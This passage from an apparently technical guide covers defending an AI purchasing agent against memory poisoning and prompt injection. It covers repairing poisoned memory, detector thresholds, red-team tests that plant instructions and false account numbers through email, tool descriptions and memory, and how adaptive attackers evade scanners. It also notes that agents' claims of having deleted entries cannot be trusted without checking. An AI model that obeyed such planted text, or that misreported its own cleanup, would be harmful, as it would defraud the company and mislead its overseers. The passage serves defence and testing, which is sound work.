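*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has since compared several methods on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. Each method received a list of the faulty memories, so the test did not cover finding them. "Recurrence" is the share of corrected tasks that failed again when the agent reran them with the repaired memory.

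| Method | Tasks corrected | Genuine memories kept | Recurrence | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the memory | 40.7% | 0% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| A model decides what to redo | 77.3% | 100% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links and redo only the affected steps | 85.3% | 100% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 100% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Redoing nearly every step is probably the best choice for the purchasing agent, since 18 extra model calls cost very little compared with another £14,200. The first row is a harsher test than restoring a snapshot, because a snapshot would keep the memories from before the attack.

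The benchmark provides little evidence about removing derived entries. The linking method examined 143 of them and kept 141 because they also had support from an unaffected source. It keeps an entry that has one such source, even if that source supports only part of the entry. A note that gives Harland's correct address and the false account number could therefore be kept, so the company should require separate support for the account number.

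Existing memory systems often leave entries in use after the source they were derived from has been corrected or deleted. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems by deleting or correcting source entries, or changing the tools they depended on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available to the agent. The researchers' method first withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from sound data. With complete provenance, it left no affected entries available, but it could rebuild only 5% to 45% of those it considered repairable, so the company should expect to lose most of the summaries it withdraws.

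Agents do not reliably clean their own memory when asked. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents in 24 configurations and then asked them in general terms to clean up. In 56.1% of cases, the agent removed the poison and kept every genuine memory it was supposed to keep. The researchers judged this by comparing the stored data before and after, not by what the agent claimed to have deleted.

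### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring the memory doesn't bring back the £14,200. The bank may be able to recall a payment made that morning, but after 18 days the money has probably gone. When an entry is withdrawn, Li and colleagues' system logs each tool action that depended on it as one to reverse, or as "leaked" if it can't be reversed. The system doesn't reverse anything itself, but the company can use the log as a list of harms to deal with.

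The agent also can't take back messages it has sent. If it told Harland on day 13 that it had paid, someone has to send a correction. If it gave the false account number to the warehouse's agent, that agent's store needs the same search and repair, and so do any notes shared between offices. The company should send the other operators the false number, the date it arrived and a list of the messages that contained it.

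A model trained on the agent's notes between day 12 and day 30 may have learned the false number, and deleting the notes won't change the model. The company has to restore a version from before that training and retrain it on clean data.

The repair can do harm if it reruns old steps with live tools. For example, replaying a month of sessions could pay every supplier twice. Wang and colleagues allow a step with outside effects to run again only if the tool can be reset or its effects reversed.

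### When the source is still there

If the directory still lists the account ending in 4471, the restored agent will read it on the first Monday after the restore and write the same note again. A web page, an email in the inbox or another agent can also reintroduce the claim. Restoring an old release may also bring back an old scanner or a key that the company has since cancelled.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, scores recovery methods in a way that counts this risk:

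RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

ER measures how much of the poison is gone, UR how much useful memory remains, and RR how well the store resists the poison's return. H is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is zero if either is zero, so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. If a method removed all the poison and kept everything useful but half of the poison came back, it would score about 0.5.

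The best of seven methods removed every entry from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. It handled four of the five kinds of poison tested, but not poison mixed into legitimate entries. The detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036 when used for recovery, because the poison consisted of plausible false facts.

Before resuming, the company should correct the directory, cancel the intruder's access and quarantine the emails or pages involved. It can also use ordinary code to reject any payment or new memory that contains the account ending in 4471. This blocks that account number whatever its source, but an attacker can open another account.

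### How long to keep snapshots

On day 30, the last clean snapshot is 19 days old. A company that deleted snapshots after two weeks would have only poisoned ones left.

Planted memories can also stay dormant until a particular topic comes up. Researchers choose the delay in their experiments, so published results don't show how long real attackers wait. The company can plan around its own calendar instead. If the agent renews contracts once a year, a false note about renewals could do nothing for 365 days. The accounts department might take another 90 days to notice the error, and the investigation could last 30:

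365 + 90 + 30 = 485 days

The company could keep daily snapshots for 90 days and weekly ones after that, about 147 in total, rather than one for each of those days. A full restoration from a weekly snapshot may discard up to six more days of work, or 1,200 entries. The company has to keep provenance records for as long as the snapshots, or selective restoration becomes impossible for older attacks.

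### Clean or merely quiet

A repaired store may cause no trouble for weeks simply because nobody has asked about Harland. Even a search that no longer finds the false number is weak evidence that the repair worked, because an entry can disappear from the search results and still reveal the information when a model reads it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a benchmark, MemCut, that tests forgetting both through the agent's ordinary search and by giving a model the surviving entries directly.

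| Sign of a quiet store | Stronger sign of a clean one |
|---|---|
| No wrong payment since the repair | The affected tasks, reworded in several ways, give correct results in an isolated test |
| The agent's search doesn't return the false number | Software has read every entry, summary, index and cache without finding it |
| The agent reports that it deleted the note | A comparison of the store before and after confirms it |
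| Nobody has found another poisoned entry | Investigators know how the poison entered and have accounted for all 61 entries |
| The first session after the repair went well | The false number hasn't reappeared after several sessions of new writing |

The isolated test should include a new search of the repaired store. *MemPoison* (2026) deletes the planted entry, then reruns both the retrieval and the response. A tester who only removes the entry from the old prompt could miss another copy in the store.

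Searching for "4471" works because summaries usually preserve account numbers. But summaries can reword a false rule such as "Harland's invoices don't need an order", so a person or a model has to read every remaining entry about Harland or order matching. According to *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), earlier research treats verified forgetting as an unsolved problem. The company should therefore keep requiring a clerk to approve payments to Harland until the agent has handled several of its invoices correctly. It should also keep the quarantined entries in case the false number returns.

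## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the checks

Even after an attack, nearly everything the company's scanner reads will be harmless. That limits how far anyone can trust its alarms, however good the scanner is.

The detection rate is the share of poisoned items that a scanner flags. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on the other two rates and on how common poisoned items are:

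precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and π is the base rate, the share of items that are poisoned.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 documents are poisoned and the scanner catches 95% of them.

| False alarm rate | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
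| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Even in the last row, half of the alarms are false and five poisoned documents still get through. The table also understates the problem, because raising a threshold to reduce false alarms usually lowers the detection rate too. Overall accuracy would hide these failures, since a scanner that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of these documents correctly.

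In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect for a detector that did very well on ordinary test data. Its precision fell from 89% when one text in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was.

On the open web, attacks seem to be rarer still. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 8 per million. The true figure is higher, because the search covered only known phrases. At 8 per million, if a scanner caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.01% of clean pages, about one alarm in 14 would be real. An invoice inbox probably has a higher base rate, because fraudsters target it, and the company can roughly estimate that rate from the frauds it has already caught.

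### Choosing a threshold

The number of alarms that people can review sets an upper limit. If 200 emails arrive each working day and a clerk can properly check ten alarms, the false alarm rate can't exceed 5%. That limit applies to all the checks together. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives the combined rate when any one of several independent checks can raise an alarm:

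F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

Three checks with 1% false alarms each would produce about six a day from those 200 emails, instead of two.

Below that limit, the choice of threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose the inbox receives 50,000 emails a year, ten of them malicious. A false alarm costs £4 in a clerk's time. A missed malicious email costs £1,420 on average, because the payment tool stops nine out of ten attempts to steal £14,200. The agent also reads 500,000 web pages a year, four of them malicious, and missing one costs £50. These figures are invented, but a company can substitute its own.

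| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Yearly cost, inbox | Yearly cost, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 0% | 0% | £14,200 | £200 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | £2,700 | £20,000 |
| Low | 98% | 10% | £20,300 | £200,000 |

The medium threshold is narrowly the cheapest for the inbox. If the company received one malicious email a year instead of ten, the high threshold would be much cheaper, so the company should recalculate as it learns more about how often malicious emails arrive.

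For web pages, having a clerk review alarms costs more than the attacks do. The software can instead withhold a flagged page and let the agent use another. If each false alarm then costs a penny, the high threshold costs about £45 a year. The supplier directory doesn't need a threshold, because a clerk confirms each of its roughly 40 account changes a year.

The software should choose the threshold by the channel an item came through, because it knows the channel for certain. Shire and Kim warn that basing the threshold on features of the text, such as its format, could let attackers evade the detector, because attackers control those features.

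A false alarm rate that sounds low for one item can be high for a whole task. At 1% per item, a session that reads 60 items has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Long documents have the same problem if the scanner splits them into segments and flags the document when any segment looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 1% rate per segment becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 segments. Keeping the whole document's rate at 1% would require about 0.0025% per segment. Both calculations assume that segments are independent, but neighbouring segments aren't, so it is better to set the threshold using whole documents of typical length.

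A detector's score is not the probability that a text is an attack. Shire and Kim gave one detector 1,472 harmless texts chosen to resemble attacks, and it scored about a third of them at 0.9 or above. No reasonable threshold would let that third through and still stop attacks. They also trained the same detector five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A company should therefore set the threshold again whenever it updates its detector.

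### Why a benchmark's rates may not hold

The detector that flagged so many harmless texts had an F1 score above 98 out of 100 on ordinary test data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a detector with acceptable overall scores may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

Ordinary business text can differ from a benchmark in ways that are hard to anticipate, and these differences can change how often a detector raises false alarms. ProtectAI v2, which flagged 30% of clean AgentDojo outputs in Liu's comparison, flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 67% of clean τ-bench outputs. A detector's settings can also affect its false alarm rate. Sheltron, another detector, flagged 86% of clean τ-bench outputs when they were labelled "other", but 4.4% when they were correctly labelled "tool result".

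Extra training may not help with unfamiliar text. Shire and Kim retrained their detector with 419 more harmless examples that used the vocabulary of attacks. False alarms on specially written texts of that kind fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on similar texts from public collections they stayed at 31%. These texts were all hard cases about security, so a company that handles mostly invoices should see far fewer false alarms. The scanner might still block the IT department's advice on phishing.

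A company can set the threshold by running the detector over a month of its own logged emails and tool outputs and having someone read whatever it flags. It should then check the false alarm rate on the following month's data. Testers can measure how many attacks the detector catches by inserting attacks into copies of the same emails and tool outputs.

### Testing from end to end

The company tests whether a poisoned item would lead to a payment by planting harmless, marked items through every channel on its source map and tracking them, because scanner rates don't show this. The testers use a fictitious supplier, a bank account that the company owns, and a copy of the agent whose payment tool sends no money.

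| Channel | What the testers do | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice email | Hide an instruction to pay the test account | The scanner, then the payment tool |
| Supplier directory | Change the test supplier's account number directly in the database | The signature check |
| Policy wiki | Propose an exemption from order matching | The reviewer |
| Tool description | Add a sentence to an approved description | The hash check when the tool loads |
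| Memory | Send an email with a false account number, then ask for a related payment a week later | The limits on what a note can authorise |
| Warehouse's agent | Put a false delivery on a test web page that it reads | Comparison with the warehouse's own count |

For each item, the testers record whether a check stopped it before the planner read it, whether it changed the plan, and whether it caused an action. An email that changes the plan but causes no payment is a near miss, because the company was relying on the payment tool alone to stop it.

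They also record how long detection took. Harland's altered account number went unnoticed for 18 days, and a test might show that only a supplier's complaint would have revealed it. The report should give the slowest detection time as well as the typical one, and list the items nobody noticed. If it left those items out, the average detection time would look better the more of them the company missed.

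To measure lost work, the company runs last month's genuine invoices through the agent with the checks on and then off. It compares the number of invoices paid correctly, the delays and the hours clerks spend on alarms.

The rollback needs a rehearsal too. Testers plant a marked note on a date they keep secret, let the agent work for two weeks, and then report a wrong payment for the recovery team to trace and repair. They record how long each step took, how many good entries were lost, and whether the marker reappears in later sessions. Afterwards, they search every store for their markers, because any test note left behind is a false entry in the agent's memory.

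Some testers should adapt their attacks to the scanner, because the scanners that stopped nearly every fixed attack often failed against people who adapted. The company could give two skilled testers the scanner's design and two weeks to get an attack past it, then ask how many attempts they needed for their first success.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack never succeeds in n independent trials, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

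p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. A single success would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Even 1% is not very reassuring for an open inbox, where an attacker can keep trying.

The trials also have to be independent. If 300 emails are really ten ideas in 30 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials would, and after ten trials without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The bound covers only the kinds of attack in the test, not new kinds that an adaptive attacker might devise.

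When estimating a check's failure rate, testers should count only the trials that reached it. Suppose they send 300 emails, the scanner stops 270, the planner ignores another 24, and the payment tool blocks the last six. The whole system has passed 300 trials, but the payment tool has passed only six, so its own failure rate could be as high as 39%. Testers should also run the test with the scanner switched off.

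The same formula applies to false alarms. *PVDetector* (2026) set its threshold to flag at most 1% of clean queries, using a sample of 100. Even if a detector flags none of 100 clean items, its actual false alarm rate could be 3%. Confirming the 0.01% rate in the earlier example would take about 30,000 clean items with no false alarms. Logged emails and tool outputs could supply that many, but someone would have to check that they were clean.

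### Checks that miss the same attacks

Multiplying the miss rates of several checks underestimates how many attacks get past all of them if the checks tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.1% getting past all three. But if 8% of attacks are polite false statements that none of the three can recognise, at least 8% get through, which is 80 times the estimate, and adding a fourth check of the same kind won't help. *SAGE* (2026) expresses this mathematically and warns that checks are likely to fail together if they share training data or an underlying model.

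Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap among five checks on actions that an agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Four were language models, and the fifth was a program with 174 text rules. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
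| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two language models missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, whereas the rules and a model failed nearly independently. Some of the overlap between models arises because certain cases are hard for any check. These results are a good reason to combine different kinds of check, but not to expect independence everywhere. On an outside collection of harder cases, the rules alone missed 52.9% of the actions, and their misses overlapped more with the models'. Yang didn't test adaptive attackers, who could look for actions that both kinds of check miss.

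A check's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule program's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses, but they caught nothing that had got past any group of three language models.

How a tester counts referrals can change the result. One model referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, and five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether these counted as caught or missed. A referred action should count as caught only if the company has someone available who would stop it.

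To measure overlap between the checks, the company has to run every check on every test item, including items that another check has already blocked. In normal use the software stops at the first alarm, so ordinary logs don't record which items the later checks would have missed.

### What frameworks and law ask for

Four documents that a builder or assessor is likely to meet differ mainly in their legal force.

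| Document | What it asks for | Legal force | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA's addendum on agents | Risk assessment, then suitable controls | Voluntary | How well each control has to work |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nothing; it describes attacks and possible defences | None | How often an attack or defence succeeds |
| Secure Controls Framework | Validation, cleaning and monitoring of agents' data | Only what a company or contract gives it | Detection rates, false alarms and trials |
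| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Binding for high-risk systems | What level is appropriate |

CSA finalised its addendum, *Securing Agentic AI*, in June 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the addendum's measures may not suit every organisation, and that companies should keep re-evaluating their controls as AI improves and after significant system changes. This advice gives companies a reason to repeat their tests but doesn't define a passing result.

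ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and it is most useful for finding gaps in a test plan. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers false information as well as planted instructions, so a test that plants only instructions would be incomplete. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers altered tool descriptions, and MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers memory and earlier messages in a conversation. One of the defences ATLAS lists, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, is to authenticate and validate memory updates and to check memories again before the agent acts on them.

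The Secure Controls Framework is a free catalogue of 1,534 controls that companies use to organise their security work. One of them, *Data Pipeline & Input Integrity*, calls for mechanisms to "validate, sanitize and monitor" all the data that agents take in. A company could meet this control as easily with a poor scanner as with a good one.

Of the four, only Article 15 is law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. It probably doesn't cover the purchasing agent, because paying suppliers isn't a listed use, but it would cover an agent that screens job applicants.

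Providers must declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the European Commission's *Article 15* sets no minimum and directs the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks. It also defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, so the term doesn't cover a false record in a supplier directory. Planting such a record may still fall under the broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its outputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

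### What an assessor should ask to see

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the law into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. These are reasonable first questions, but a provider could answer yes to both even if the error rates were high and the system failed the tests, so an assessor should also ask for the results.

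| Check | Evidence to ask for | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source map | Recent logged prompts, with every passage traced to a listed source | An architecture diagram |
| Hashes and signatures | A demonstration in which an altered record stops a payment, and a list of who can change the trusted keys | A statement that the data is signed |
| Scanner | The threshold for each source, false alarms on the company's own data, and results from adaptive testers | A benchmark score |
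| Confirmation of facts | Records of calls to suppliers, including where each phone number came from | A written policy |
| Memory and trust labels | A planted claim that keeps its label through a summary and a later session, and that the payment tool then refuses | A list of the labels |
| Versions and review | A planted change that a reviewer rejected, and an old payment reconstructed from the logs | A repository with a long history |
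| Recovery | A timed report of a rehearsal, with the entries lost and any that came back | A backup schedule |
| All checks together | The test items that every check missed | Miss rates multiplied together |

Each result should come with the number of trials, the date, and the exact versions of the agent, model and scanner. The version that ran may not be the one the company requested. In Yang's experiment, the provider supplied a different model version for 50 of one model's 112 batches, and most of these substitutions were visible only in the records kept for each call.

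The assessor should also ask what has changed since the test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and its partners advise repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model. A new data source or a new model is an equally good reason to retest an agent.

The assessor should choose a few records at random, ask the company's staff to alter them, and watch them do it. If a report contains no failures, the assessor should find out who wrote the attacks and how many reached each check.
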